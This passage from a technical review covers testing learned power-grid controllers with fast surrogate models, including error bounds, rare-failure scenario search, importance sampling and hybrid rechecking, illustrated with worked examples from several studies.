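If the solver can calculate derivatives, the search can start at a random point, work out how the error would change with each starting value, move in the direction of steepest increase, and repeat. It can get stuck on a minor peak, so it restarts from several random points. When derivatives aren't available, for example because the reference is a piece of hardware, Ellinas and colleagues use ECP, which Fourati, Kharrat and colleagues (2025) designed in *Every Call is Precious* for functions that take a long time to evaluate. ECP skips points that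 are unlikely to beat the largest value found so far.

The surrogates, each with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, modelled generators with two, four and six states. Both kinds of search found larger errors than random sampling did with the same number of evaluations. When Ellinas and colleagues shrank the operating region towards its centre, the largest error fell substantially, which suggests that the worst errors lie near the edge. They propose that the behaviour is harder to learn there because some variables change much faster than others. Large errors near the edge would be a problem for testing controllers, because rare failures are also likely to lie there.

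Sampling for variety favours trajectories unlike those already in the test set. It gave a broader picture of the average error, but direct search was still better at finding the maximum error.

The search was limited to 100 trajectory evaluations per model, including ten random restarts. This is very few for a generator with six states, because trying every combination of just three values per state would take 729. If the worst region fills 1% of the box, 100 random draws miss it 37% of the time. A directed search should do better, but with so few evaluations it is not guaranteed to find the largest error. Ellinas and colleagues describe the results as the largest errors found, not as proved maxima. To apply the theorem, a tester would have to add a safety margin to these errors, and the experiments do not show how large it should be.

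A search on the component alone also leaves out feedback through the grid's voltage, so the error it finds may be smaller than the interface error inside the simulator, which is the error the theorem limits.

When the tester has recordings of a real component but no reference model, there is nothing to search. Ellinas and colleagues then use conformal prediction to put an interval around the current. With few calibration cases, the standard method covered the true value less often than the intended 95%. A more cautious version was more reliable but gave wider intervals. They call this part validation, but their recordings came from a detailed simulation, so the experiment shows only agreement with another model.

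Even with real recordings, the tester could not use the interval directly in the theorem, which needs a limit that holds at every moment of the run. If a run has 1,000 time steps and each interval covers 95% of values, about 50 values will fall outside their intervals. The tester could instead calibrate on the largest error in each run, which would give one limit that holds for the whole run with 95% probability.

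Ellinas and colleagues conclude that their surrogates are promising within restricted operating regions but are not yet general replacements for the original models. The networks learned to predict only 0.2 seconds ahead, so a ten-second simulation would have to chain at least 50 predictions.

### Adding a controller

The theorem assumes that both runs receive the same inputs. In a closed-loop test, the controller reads the state of the run it is in, so a surrogate error can also change the controller's actions. Ellinas and colleagues do not cover this case, and the extension that follows is an unpublished inference from their theorem.

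Suppose that one unit of state error changes the controller's action by at most Lπ, and that one unit of change in the action alters the states' rate of change by at most Lu. The growth rate then becomes

α = μ + Ly Kyx + Lu Lπ

If the action also affects the voltages directly, Kyx increases too. In the earlier example, with Lu = 1 and Lπ = 0.5, α doubles from 0.5 to 1, so the allowed interface error for a five-second run falls from 0.0048 to 0.00075. The same surrogate in the same grid could therefore pass with a controller that reacts weakly and fail with one that reacts strongly.

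*SD-DPC* (Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa, 2026) proves a similar result for systems that advance in steps. If the plant alone multiplies a state error by Lx in one step, the plant with a controller multiplies it by at most Lx + Lu Lπ. The paper's controllers are short sums of known functions, so Lπ can be calculated directly from the coefficients. For a neural network, a simple upper limit on Lπ is the product of the sensitivities of all its layers, but this is often far too high.

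These calculations also leave out the controller's ability to reduce errors. Suppose a plant's next state is 0.9x + 0.2u and the controller chooses u = −x. An error in x shrinks to 0.7 of its size at each step, but the bound adds the magnitudes of the two effects, 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and so predicts growth without limit. A tester can avoid some of this pessimism by estimating the growth rate for the plant and controller together, but then has to repeat the estimate for every new controller.

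A controller that switches lines on or off has no finite Lπ. Suppose it opens a connection whenever a line's loading exceeds 95%. If the loading is 95.1% in the reference run and 94.9% in the surrogate run, the controller opens the connection only in the reference run. The two runs then continue on different grids, and a slightly more accurate surrogate may not remove the difference.

If both runs take the same switching actions, the theorem can still apply between those actions. Many policies give each option a score and choose the highest. If a state error of e changes any score by at most s × e, the error cannot change the choice as long as the best option leads by more than 2s × e. The tester can check this lead at every decision and send the run to the full simulator when the lead is too small.

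Each switching action also changes the constants, so a tester would need a separate set for each grid configuration that the controller reaches. *Residual-Informed Learning of Solutions to Algebraic Loops* (2025) deals with a similar problem on a 14-node grid, where a short circuit changes the equations, by training one network for the fault and another for the rest of the time. The error left over from one stretch of the run carries into the next, where it can grow by a factor of e^(αT). With α = 0.5 per second, five minutes between decisions would give a factor of e¹⁵⁰, so the bound is useful only for short periods around a fault or a switching action.

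Within such a period, the tester can use the error bound to decide whether the plant passed. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa show that if a run satisfies a limit by a large enough margin, any run within the error bound also satisfies it. Suppose the limit-state function changes by at most one unit per unit of error, and the error stays within 0.05 throughout. If the function's lowest value in a surrogate run is 0.08, the plant also passes on the reference simulator. If the lowest value is 0.03, the plant could pass or fail there, so the tester has to repeat the run with the full physics.

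Researchers who train controllers on surrogates also rely on the full solver. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), a paper on fluid flow control, proves that a single small adjustment based on a surrogate can improve the result in the full solver. Extending the proof to a whole trajectory would require measuring a smoothness constant, so the paper instead tests closed-loop performance in the full solver.

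## How are rare failure scenarios generated?

A faster simulator does not make failures more common among randomly drawn scenarios, so other methods choose scenarios deliberately, with one of two aims. A developer repairing a controller needs some failures to study, and it hardly matters how the search found them. An owner deciding whether to switch the controller on needs to know how often it will fail, so failures must appear in proportion to their probability, or the tester must know exactly how far the sample departs from those proportions.

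A list of failures doesn't answer the owner's question, because anyone who searches hard enough will nearly always find some. A tester who can remove ten power lines at once can black out almost any grid, whatever the controller does. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, make the same point about self-driving cars, noting that an oncoming car can always swerve across at the last moment and cause a collision that no controller could avoid. They call the search for any failure "falsification". Falsification works on much larger systems than formal proof does, but it generally can't show that no failures exist.

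### Listing outages and generating them

Enumeration needs only a list of components and a solver. A 118-node test grid with 186 lines has 17,205 pairs of lines, 1.06 million triples and 48 million sets of four. At a hundredth of a second per power flow, checking them takes three minutes, three hours and five and a half days respectively. The result covers every combination up to the chosen number of outages, but only for one operating state, so the checks have to be repeated when demand changes. Enumeration also treats the outages as simultaneous, so it cannot show how their order or timing affects a controller that reacts between them.

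In *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) try to avoid the list altogether. They use a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic sample remains. Here the sample is a set of k outages, and the model takes the current state of the grid as input.

Training such a model requires severe examples, which the tester lacks. Mai and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the severity of an outage, using only the intact grid and single outages. This network scores a large pool of outage combinations, and the highest-scoring ones become training data, with the most weight on the most severe. During generation, the same network also pushes each sample towards higher predicted severity. The program then treats the k largest entries in each sample as outages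 and checks the result with an AC power flow.

On four public test grids with 14 to 118 nodes, this method found more severe outages than uniform random sampling did with the same number of power-flow calculations. Uniform sampling is easy to beat because most random outages are harmless. The severity network is a weak point because any interaction between outages that it misses may never enter the training data. In the 2024 power-flow competition, networks trained on single outages became less accurate when two lines were out. The method can also exclude outages that split the grid into islands, which include some of the worst.

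Mai and colleagues let the operator choose how many generated outages to check based on an acceptable probability of missing severe cases. If each outage independently has a 5% chance of being severe, 60 outages have a 95% chance of including at least one severe case. Finding all the severe cases is much harder. The checks also can't be used to estimate how likely severe outages are to occur, because the model draws outages for their severity, regardless of their likelihood.

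### Trained adversaries

An adversary is a program that chooses disturbances and earns a reward when the controller under test fails. Training one requires a simulator, a definition of failure and enough runs, and produces a policy that generates failing scenarios. Unlike enumeration, an adversary can time its disturbances and respond to what the controller does.

Most of this work concerns road vehicles. In *GOOSE*, Ransiek, Plaum and colleagues (2024) warn that adversaries can create situations that are unrealistic because the tested system could not possibly handle them. Their agent repeatedly changes the path of one other vehicle and simulates the resulting scenario. Its reward is −1 for each attempt until the scenario meets all the goals, which include a certain distance between the vehicles and conditions on the other vehicle's acceleration and steering. The agent generated safety-critical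 scenarios for braking, cutting in and cutting out, three situations based on a UN regulation for lane-keeping systems.

A grid tester could set similar limits on how fast demand rises or how many faults occur in an hour. These limits rule out impossible scenarios, but every scenario within them is equally acceptable. An adversary may therefore produce a very unlikely coincidence even when a much more likely failure exists. It may also keep finding the same weakness, because finding a new one earns no extra reward.

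### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) puts probability into the reward. It needs a disturbance model, which gives the probability p(xₜ) of each disturbance xₜ, such as a change in wind or a line fault. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) gives the standard reward:

- log p(xₜ) at each step while the run continues
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the distance by which it missed one
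- a constant, usually 0, if the run reaches a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total has the most likely sequence of disturbances. Suppose a grid would fail after either one fault that has a probability of 1 in 100,000 or three separate faults that each have a probability of 1 in 100. The totals are −11.5 and −13.8, so the search selects the single fault.

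The distance d can come from the limit-state function, and the search uses it to measure how close a quiet run came to failure. If d is in minutes and a harmless run misses the failure by nine minutes, the run scores −9, not counting its quiet steps, which is better than the score of either failure. The tester therefore has to multiply d by a number large enough that no miss scores better than a failure.

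The search uses reinforcement learning or tree search to try sequences of disturbances and explore the promising ones further. The simulator can remain a black box. In one version, Lee and colleagues control only the seed of its random-number generator, which would suit commercial software whose internal state is hidden. They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and searched for the most likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft.

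They also ran ACAS X side by side with its predecessor and searched for encounters in which only the new system failed. The same method would be useful for comparing a learned controller with the conventional one it replaces. Many grid failures would defeat any controller, so searching for cases where only the learned controller fails would find the harm that the replacement adds. The method could also compare a controller before and after retraining.

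AST finds likely failure paths but does not estimate the total probability of failure. The most likely path could have a probability of 1 in 100,000, while a thousand other paths, each with a probability of 1 in a million, together contribute a hundred times as much risk. The search may also miss the most likely path. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, but disturbances in a storm are correlated unless the simulator's state includes the storm.

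### Importance sampling

To estimate the failure probability itself, the tester can draw scenarios from a distribution q that favours failure, called the proposal, and correct for it afterwards. If p(x) is the nominal probability of scenario x, its weight is

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

A scenario that the proposal makes a hundred times too common counts for one hundredth. With N runs, the estimate of the failure probability P is

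P̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ)

where F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. On average the estimate is exactly right for any proposal that can produce every failing scenario.

Suppose that the only disturbance is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that the plant fails when it exceeds 3.5. The failure probability is about 0.00023. Plain sampling needs about 430,000 runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%, because only one run in 4,300 fails. Now draw from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred on 3.5. Half of the runs fail, and the weight is

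w(x) = exp(6.125 − 3.5x)

A draw of 3.5 has a weight of 0.0022, and a draw of 4 has a weight of 0.0004. The failing runs have an average weight of 0.00047. Half of all runs fail, so the estimate is half that average, or 0.00023, which is the correct value.

The number of runs for a relative error r follows from a variance formula given by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*. If w₀ is the average weight of a failure when failures occur with their nominal probabilities, then

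N = (w₀/P − 1)/r²

Plain sampling has w₀ = 1. In the example w₀ is 0.00115, so N is about 400, roughly a thousandth of the number plain sampling needs. The proposal helps only if w₀ is below 1, and a poor proposal performs worse than plain sampling. Centring the proposal on 7 instead of 3.5 makes practically every draw a failure, but most of these draws are so improbable under the original distribution that their weights are negligible. The estimate then depends on the few draws close to 3.5, so the number of runs rises to about 150,000.

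A proposal that overlooks some of the failures is more dangerous, because nothing in the results reveals the omission. If the plant also fails when the disturbance falls below −3.5, the true probability doubles to 0.00047, but the proposal centred on 3.5 produces such a value only about once in 800 billion draws. A tester who makes 400 runs will almost certainly report about 0.00023, half the true value, with an estimated error of about 10%. The estimate is still right on average, but only because of draws too rare to occur in practice. A learned controller may well fail in several unrelated ways, so a tester should first search widely for failures and then build a proposal that covers every kind found. Retraining may move the failures, and a proposal fitted to the old controller may then miss them.

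Guo and colleagues apply the method to cascades, which they simulate in stages. At every stage, a component's probability of going out of service depends on the state of the grid. They multiply these probabilities by a factor such as 1.5 and correct the weight each time. The factor compounds along the cascade, so a sequence of ten outages becomes about 58 times as common. On the public 300-node test grid, 50,000 plain runs produced no cascade that cut off more than 1,000 MW of demand, while 2,000 weighted runs produced cascades of up to 1,400 MW, with probabilities near 10⁻⁸.

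Doubling the outage probabilities led to cascades of over 2,000 MW, with probabilities near 10⁻¹⁶, but it made the estimates for small, ordinary cascades less precise. The 10⁻¹⁶ figure is hard to take literally because it comes from multiplying many small outage probabilities, so their errors multiply too. If a cascade has 20 outages and each probability is half its true value, the result is about a million times too low. The model also assumes that the next stage of a cascade depends only on the grid's present configuration. The data centres that left the grid after a third voltage dip would break that assumption unless the model's state included the number of dips.

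### Cross-entropy updates

In a grid with hundreds of lines, nobody knows in advance where to centre the proposal. The cross-entropy method learns it from trial runs:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal and simulate them.
2. Score each run by how close it came to failure, or how severe the failure was, and keep the highest-scoring tenth, called the elite.
3. Change the proposal so that it resembles the elite.
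4. Repeat, then fix the proposal and draw a new batch for the estimate.

In the normal example, the top tenth of a batch centred on 0 averages about 1.75. If the second batch is centred there, its top tenth averages about 3.5, so two rounds are enough. The method needs a score that rises as runs get closer to failure. If every harmless run scores zero, the top tenth of a first batch without failures is arbitrary and doesn't show where to move the proposal distribution. The method also needs a family of proposal distributions that can represent the failures. A single normal distribution, for example, can concentrate on only one of two separate failure regions at a time.

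The standard form weights the elite samples by the nominal distribution and stops moving its target once they are all failures. Without these two safeguards, the centre in the example would move past 3.5 towards the wasteful proposal at 7.

### Secondary overloads after a common fault

Almada and colleagues give the most complete grid example. They study the lasting overloads that sometimes occur elsewhere in the grid when protection briefly opens one phase of a line. They apply the cross-entropy method to these overloads, using their fast model instead of the EMT simulator.

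The fast model is a set of linear swing equations for the angles and frequencies at all 240 nodes. While the phase is open, the model multiplies the line's coupling by a factor α and adds random disturbances of strength σ at the two ends of the line. Afterwards the coupling returns to normal and the disturbances stop. Both the average response and its spread follow from ordinary equations, so fitting α and σ doesn't require random sampling.

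They fitted α and σ to 1,150 EMT simulations of faults, covering 25 lines in 46 operating states each. The states scaled all power injections to between 75 and 120% of normal, and the phase stayed open for 0.8 seconds. The best fit was α = 0.516, compared with the baseline of two-thirds, and σ = 1.5. A separate circuit calculation for one representative line gave an α of 0.560, so physics explains most of the difference from two-thirds and the fit accounts for the rest.

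Almada and colleagues tested the model on 25 other lines, left the phase open for 1.5 seconds, and compared the angles and frequencies one second after it closed. With the baseline coupling and no randomness, the error was 24 to 40% of the size of the state. Fitting only the coupling reduced the error to between 17 and 29% in most cases. Fitting both the coupling and the randomness reduced it to between 9.7 and 15%, with an average of 9.8%. Fitting separate values for each line brought little further improvement, so they kept one pair for the whole grid.

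This does test transfer to new fault locations. However, each EMT run is deterministic, so σ has to match the spread between operating states, not chance variation in the fault itself. The random disturbances still contribute to every overload probability the model produces.

For the screening, a fault is equally likely to occur on any of 329 lines, and the time the phase stays open follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 seconds. The score is the total overload time across all monitored lines within ten seconds, so two lines overloaded for three seconds each give a score of six. The search runs 20 rounds of 250 simulations. After each round, it moves the line probabilities and the mean duration a tenth of the way towards their values in the 25 highest-scoring simulations. The final proposal still contains about 12% of the original equal probabilities, so every line can still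 be sampled and the weight for any line is limited. The estimate then comes from a new batch of simulations.

The table compares the results with plain sampling of the same fast model. Its last column is calculated from the standard errors that Almada and colleagues report.

| Total overload time exceeded | Probability, cross-entropy | Probability, plain sampling | Cross-entropy runs, including the search | Plain runs needed for the same precision |
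|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 5.60% | 5.61% | 30,000 | 19,000 |
| 0.5 seconds | 2.63% | 2.64% | 45,000 | 86,000 |
| 5 seconds | 0.77% | 0.79% | 110,000 | 144,000 |
| 10 seconds | 0.27% | 0.29% | 160,000 | 68,000 |

Cross-entropy was two to five times as fast as plain sampling in the reported computing times. But plain sampling used more runs and gave smaller errors, and Almada and colleagues say the two weren't compared at equal precision. At equal precision, cross-entropy needs about half as many runs as plain sampling for the 0.5-second threshold and about three quarters as many for the 5-second one. For the 10-second event, the rarest, it needs more than twice as many, although importance sampling should help most there. Almada and colleagues explain that the search always aims at the highest scores, whichever threshold the tester cares about. A well-placed proposal can achieve the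 thousandfold gain seen in the normal example, but this one was not well placed for the 10-second event.

The method also maps which lines and transformers each initial fault endangers. Some faults mainly threatened a distant element, while others mainly threatened the faulted line itself. A single risk score would hide this difference. Almada and colleagues intend the map to help choose which cases need a full EMT run.

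They acknowledge several limits. All the probabilities come from the fast model, and the close agreement between the two sampling methods shows only that both estimate that model's probabilities correctly. The tests compared the state at one moment. They did not compare how long overloads last or how likely long ones are, and no EMT runs checked these. The screening applies one pair of fitted numbers to 329 lines, although the EMT comparisons covered only 50. It assumes that the phase always reconnects successfully. It also takes hours per threshold, so it is still a proof of concept.

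Another weakness is the line-flow formula, which, like a DC load flow, makes flow proportional to the angle. This is accurate only for small angles. In one severe fault shown in detail, the angle reached 3.77 radians in the EMT run and 4.24 in the fast model. At 3.77 radians, the proportional formula gives more than six times the flow of the sine formula, and in the wrong direction. The fast model is therefore least reliable for severe faults, which are the events it is supposed to count. It also contains no learned controller, so the study tests the scenario method and the surrogate, but not a closed loop.

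### Steering generative models

The screening varied only the line and the duration. A full scenario also includes weather, demand and generation across a region, and no simple formula describes how these vary together. Generative models learn this joint distribution from data.

Such models also have limits as a source of test scenarios. *An LLM-Enabled Frequency-Aware Flow Diffusion Model for Natural-Language-Guided Power System Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that historical data often lack rare extremes and that standard diffusion training tends to smooth out fast changes. A sudden ramp in wind power may therefore be generated as too gradual. *Operationally Feasible Synthetic Power-Grid Scenarios via Learning the AC-Operable Joint Distribution* (2026) builds feasibility into the training because only a small part of all conceivable grid states satisfies the power-flow equations and operating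 limits. This is sensible for the starting state of a test, but a model that favours operable states should not also generate the states that follow a fault.

Even a perfect generative model would seldom produce rare events. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) combines a diffusion model with importance sampling. As the model removes noise, the method pushes each sample towards the event, using a smooth score that rises as the sample approaches the threshold. A yes-or-no score would not show which way to push. To correct for the push, the method multiplies the sample's weight at every step by the probability of that step without the push, divided by its probability with the push. Periodically, it discards samples with low weights and copies those with high weights, much as splitting methods copy runs that come close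 to failure. The method produces a weighted set of extreme samples and an estimate of the event's probability. As with any importance-sampling proposal, a poor push makes the estimate less precise but leaves it right on average.

They tested this on a model that imitates a climate simulator and produces monthly averages of temperature, humidity, rainfall and wind. The test event was a July in the Pacific Northwest that is both extremely hot and extremely dry, at three levels of rarity. They calculated the reference values from about ten million plain samples.

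| Reference probability | Steered estimate divided by the reference | Speed-up over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00314 | 0.97 | 9× |
| 0.000212 | 0.99 | 47× |
| 0.0000139 | 1.04 | 1,413× |

The speed-ups account for the extra time that each steered sample takes. The gain grows as events become rarer, which testers want and the grid screening did not show. However, the estimated probabilities are those of the learned model. If the model makes extreme heat too rare, steering will give a precise estimate of the wrong probability. A monthly average also misses sudden peaks in demand. It can be plausible even when the course of events is not, as in the heatwaves generated by Lin and colleagues, which began too warm and stayed steady. Using the method on a grid would also require the simulator to give every scenario a smooth score, which is difficult because of trips and switching actions.

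### Where the nominal distribution comes from

Importance sampling and steering both correct their results back to the nominal distribution, and AST computes its reward from that distribution. If the distribution is wrong, all of these methods reproduce the error. In the normal example, if the true standard deviation is 1.1 rather than the assumed 1, the failure probability is 0.00073 rather than 0.00023, about three times as high. The reported interval does not widen to reflect this error because it covers only random sampling variation.

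Outage records are a good source of fault rates for single components, since a large grid has many lines and they fail fairly often. Guo and colleagues note that there are too few records of large blackouts for reliable statistics, so researchers simulate these blackouts by building them up from outages of single components. Experts have to estimate any rates the records don't cover.

The grid studies described here mostly use assumed fault distributions. Almada, Pagnier and colleagues used the same equal line probabilities and exponential durations in their earlier study of a 118-node grid, *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026). They state that they did not take the durations from relay settings or estimate how often faults occur. The results for both grids therefore apply only once a fault has happened. Converting the 0.29% probability per fault into a yearly risk requires a fault rate.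 At 200 such faults a year, the event would happen about every 20 months, and at 20 a year, about every 17 years.

The assumed fault durations matter more. With a mean of 0.1 seconds, only 0.7% of faults keep the phase open for longer than half a second. If the protection on a real line always waited half a second before reconnecting, every fault would keep the phase open that long, and overloads would probably be far more likely.

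Dependence between faults is harder to measure than the rate of each fault, and it can change the estimated risk by more. For example, two lines on the same route might each have a 30% chance of failing on a day with a storm and a 0.1% chance on other days. If there is a storm on one day in 100, each line fails on about 0.4% of days, which outage records would show quite accurately. A tester who treats the two lines as independent would expect both to fail on the same day once in 172 years, but this actually happens about once in three years, nearly always in a storm.

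The climate model used by Subedi and colleagues shows the same effect in weather. For the rarest combination of heat and drought, multiplying the two separate probabilities gives about 1 in 100 million, but the model's joint probability is 1 in 72,000. The joint probability was 31 times the product for the mildest of the three events and 1,384 times the product for the rarest. Assuming independence can therefore cause large errors for extremes even if it causes little error on ordinary days.

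The weather distribution also changes over time. Subedi and colleagues fixed a July temperature threshold for the same region and varied the level of global warming. The probability of exceeding the threshold rose from about one in a million without warming to about 1 in 10,000 at 1.2°C, and to near certainty at 4°C. A tester who takes the weather from several decades of records is therefore partly testing the controller for a cooler climate than today's.

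A tester can measure how much the estimated failure probability depends on the assumed scenario distribution p(x) without running the simulator again. The tester replaces p(x) in the weights with another plausible distribution, then adds up the weights of the stored failures again. This works if the proposal distribution produced enough of the scenarios that the new distribution makes more common. If the failure probability ranges from 0.0001 to 0.005 across the distributions that experts consider reasonable, that range reflects the uncertainty better than a 10% interval around the estimate from any one distribution.

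The starting states need separate treatment because they depend on the controller. Historical records show the line loadings and switch positions that the old controller or the human operators produced. A new controller may run lines closer to their limits for months before a fault occurs, and a test that starts from historical states would never cover that situation. The tester can take demand, weather and faults from the nominal distribution, but should let the new controller run for some simulated time before the fault, so that the fault occurs in a state that the controller helped produce.

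## Can a failure probability be trusted if a surrogate helped to compute it?

A surrogate can contribute to a failure probability in three ways. It can classify every scenario as a pass or a failure. It can classify most scenarios, while the full simulator rechecks those near the failure threshold. Or it can only help choose the scenarios, while the full simulator determines which of them fail. The same surrogate error can make the estimate badly wrong in one arrangement and add only a few extra runs in another.

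### Counting with the surrogate alone

In the normal-distribution example, the plant fails when a random disturbance x exceeds 3.5. The limit-state function is g = 3.5 − x, and the failure probability P is 0.00023. Suppose the surrogate's version of this function, ĝ, is always 0.1 too low. The threshold then becomes 3.4 and the failure probability 0.00034, which is 45% too high. An error of 0.1 in the other direction makes the result 32% too low. If the threshold were 0, so that half of all scenarios failed, moving it by 0.1 would change the probability by only 8%. The probability of a rare failure is more sensitive because a larger share of the failures lies close to the threshold. With a threshold of 3.5, about a third of them are within 0.1 of it.

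Running the surrogate more often doesn't help. After a million runs, the 95% interval is about 300 to 370 failures per million, which excludes the true value of 233. Jing Li and Dongbin Xiu showed in 2010 that sampling a surrogate directly can give a wrong answer no matter how accurate the surrogate is, according to *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (Li and Stinis, 2015).

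In an extreme case, a surrogate could be exactly right for every safe scenario and return +0.01 for every failing one. Its root-mean-square error would be about 0.005, a twentieth of the error above, but it would detect no failures.

The grid screening by Almada and colleagues belongs to this category, since their fast model did all the counting.

### Rechecking cases near the threshold

Li and Xiu's hybrid method keeps the surrogate's result when ĝ is far from zero and runs the full simulator when it is close. For a band of half-width γ, the estimate is

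P_h = Prob(ĝ < −γ) + Prob(|ĝ| ≤ γ and g < 0)

With γ = 0.2, the tester in the example uses the full simulator to recheck every disturbance between 3.2 and 3.6, or about 530 scenarios in a million. Of these, 74 are failures. The surrogate correctly classifies the 159 scenarios above 3.6 as failures, which brings the total to the correct 233. At five minutes per EMT run, the rechecks take 44 hours, whereas a million full runs would take nine and a half years.

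The method comes with a guarantee. Outside the band, the surrogate can misjudge a scenario only if its error is larger than γ, so the estimate is wrong by at most the probability of such an error. That probability is limited by the average size of the error. If Eₘ is the m-th root of the average of |ĝ − g|ᵐ, the hybrid estimate is within ε of the true probability whenever

γ ≥ Eₘ / ε^(1/m)

E₂ is the root-mean-square error. Higher values of m give more weight to large errors, and as m grows without limit, Eₘ approaches the largest error. In the example the error is always 0.1, so Eₘ is 0.1 for every m. To guarantee P to within 10%, ε has to be 0.000023.

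| Error measure the tester knows | Required γ | Full runs per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error (m = 2) | 20.7 | 1,000,000 |
| m = 4 | 1.44 | 25,000 |
| m = 10 | 0.29 | 830 |
| Largest error anywhere | 0.1 | 250 |

Developers usually report the root-mean-square error or a similar measure. If that is all the tester has, they must recheck everything for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee becomes useful only with a limit on the largest error, which is as hard to obtain here as it was for surrogate components.

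In practice, testers use an iterative version that doesn't need γ. They sort the scenarios by |ĝ|, recheck the batch closest to zero, update the estimate, and repeat with the next batch until a batch changes the estimate by less than a set tolerance. In the example, the estimate is right after about 250 full runs in batches of 50, and one more batch confirms it.

The stopping rule can fail if the batches are too small. With a batch size of one, the scenario nearest the surrogate's threshold has an even chance of lying on the safe side. If it does, the full simulator's result matches the surrogate's, the estimate doesn't change, and the procedure stops with the 45% error intact. *Estimating Failure Probability with Neural Operator Hybrid Approach* (Li, Feng and Wang, 2023) uses a neural network as the surrogate and reduces this risk by stopping only after several small changes. Its count of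 simulations includes both the rechecks and the runs that produced the training data. Any comparison with plain Monte Carlo should include both.

Casper, Römer and Schöps (2016) also warn, in *Determination of Bond Wire Failure Probabilities in Microelectronic Packages*, that the result may depend on the batch size, which the tester has to find by trial. They studied the thin wires that connect a chip to its package. The system fails if any wire overheats, but the temperature of the hottest wire is hard to approximate because it has a kink wherever a different wire becomes the hottest. They therefore estimated each wire's failure probability separately and added the probabilities to get an upper limit for the whole package.

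A grid in which any of 186 lines may overload has the same difficulty, and the same solution works. But the upper limit can be far too high if the lines tend to overload together, because an event that overloads ten lines at once would count ten times.

### The hybrid method on power grids

In *Risk Assessment of Rare Events in Probabilistic Power Flow via Hybrid Multi-Surrogate*, Xu, Korkali and colleagues (2020) applied rechecking to steady-state power flow. Their surrogates are polynomials fitted to a small number of solved cases. A polynomial can fit the smooth effect of changing demand but not the jump when a line goes out of service, so they fitted one for the intact grid and one for each single outage. Combinations of two or more outages are so numerous, and each is so rare, that fitting polynomials to them would take longer than solving the few cases that occur, so they always solved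 the full power flow for those cases.

Each test ran a million scenarios with random demand and outages through both the hybrid method and the power flow alone.

| Grid | Failure event | Power flow alone | Hybrid method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 nodes | Voltage at one node below 95% of nominal | 1.5 hours | about 1 minute | about 90× |
| 118 nodes | Power on one line above a limit | 3.5 hours | under 5 minutes | over 40× |
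| 1,354 nodes | Power on one line above a limit | 5 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.6× |

The hybrid estimates closely matched the plain ones, even for probabilities as low as 1 in 100,000 on the smallest grid. Since both methods used the same scenarios, this is good evidence that the surrogate added little error. The probability itself is still imprecise, because a million scenarios contain only about ten failures at that probability, which leaves a relative error of about 30%.

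The speed-up shrinks because a larger grid has more lines that can fail. Two or more lines were out in 1.5% of the scenarios on the 118-node grid and in 19% on the 1,354-node grid. The surrogates don't cover these scenarios, so if every power flow takes equally long, the 19% alone limit the speed-up to about 5×. Xu and colleagues drew the outages independently. Storms make multiple outages more common, so a more realistic distribution would reduce the speed-up further. A tester looking for cascades would gain least, because multiple outages are the scenarios that matter most for that purpose.

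The running times also suggest that demand varied in a fairly simple way. Five minutes is enough for about 24,000 power flows on the 118-node grid. About 15,000 of these were used for multiple outages, which leaves about 45 for fitting each of the 187 polynomials. A complete second-order polynomial with 45 coefficients has only eight variables. Either a few common factors drove the demand at all nodes, or the polynomials left out most of the possible terms. A grid with many wind farms whose output varies independently would need more fitting runs.

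Xu and colleagues tested one quantity on one element at a time, without protection equipment or a controller. The voltage and the line power change smoothly with demand, which suits a polynomial. A trip or a switching action during the run would create the kind of jump that led them to use separate surrogates.

### Fewer rechecks

If the band contains thousands of scenarios, even rechecking them takes a long time. In *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) replace most of the rechecks with a second surrogate. They fit a rough surrogate to the whole range of scenarios, mark a buffer zone around its threshold, and run the full model at a few well-chosen points in that zone. They then fit a local polynomial to those points and use it to classify the scenarios inside the zone.

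In a test with two random inputs, the true failure probability was 2.54%. The rough surrogate, fitted to 40 full runs, gave 2.45%. Another 17 runs brought the estimate to about 2.55%, with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points over 100 repetitions. Li and Xiu's method, when limited to 17 rechecks, averaged 2.68% with a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

This comparison understates how precise the older method can be. Gaymann and colleagues stopped drawing scenarios once 17 had fallen in the buffer zone, which takes about 7,000 draws, and most of the scatter comes from that small sample. Surrogate runs take almost no time, so a tester could draw all ten million scenarios and recheck a random 17 of the 23,133 in the buffer zone. The standard deviation would be at most about 0.03 points, close to that of the new method, and the estimate would not depend on a second surrogate.

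The new method also has the same weakness as the band. In a one-dimensional test, the buffer zone was slightly too narrow to contain the whole change from safe to failing, and the estimate stayed 1.6% too low. Doubling the factor that sets the zone's width removed the error. With a real plant, the tester wouldn't know the true probability and so might not notice the problem. Rare grid failures would be a much harder test than the problems used, which had failure probabilities of about 1 to 15%, smooth limit-state functions and at most four inputs.

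### Failures far from the threshold

In the example where the plant also fails below −3.5, a surrogate that misses those failures gives a value of 6.9 at −3.5, so the scenario looks safer than almost any other. A band of 0.2 never reaches it, and the iterative version would reach it last, long after the estimate has settled. The tester therefore reports only half the true probability.

Testers can look for failures the surrogate missed by rerunning a random sample of its comfortable passes in the full simulator, but this takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that the missed failures have a probability below 0.00023, they need about 13,000 runs without a failure. Lowering that bound to 0.000023 takes about 130,000, which is about 30% of the 430,000 runs that plain Monte Carlo needs for the original estimate.

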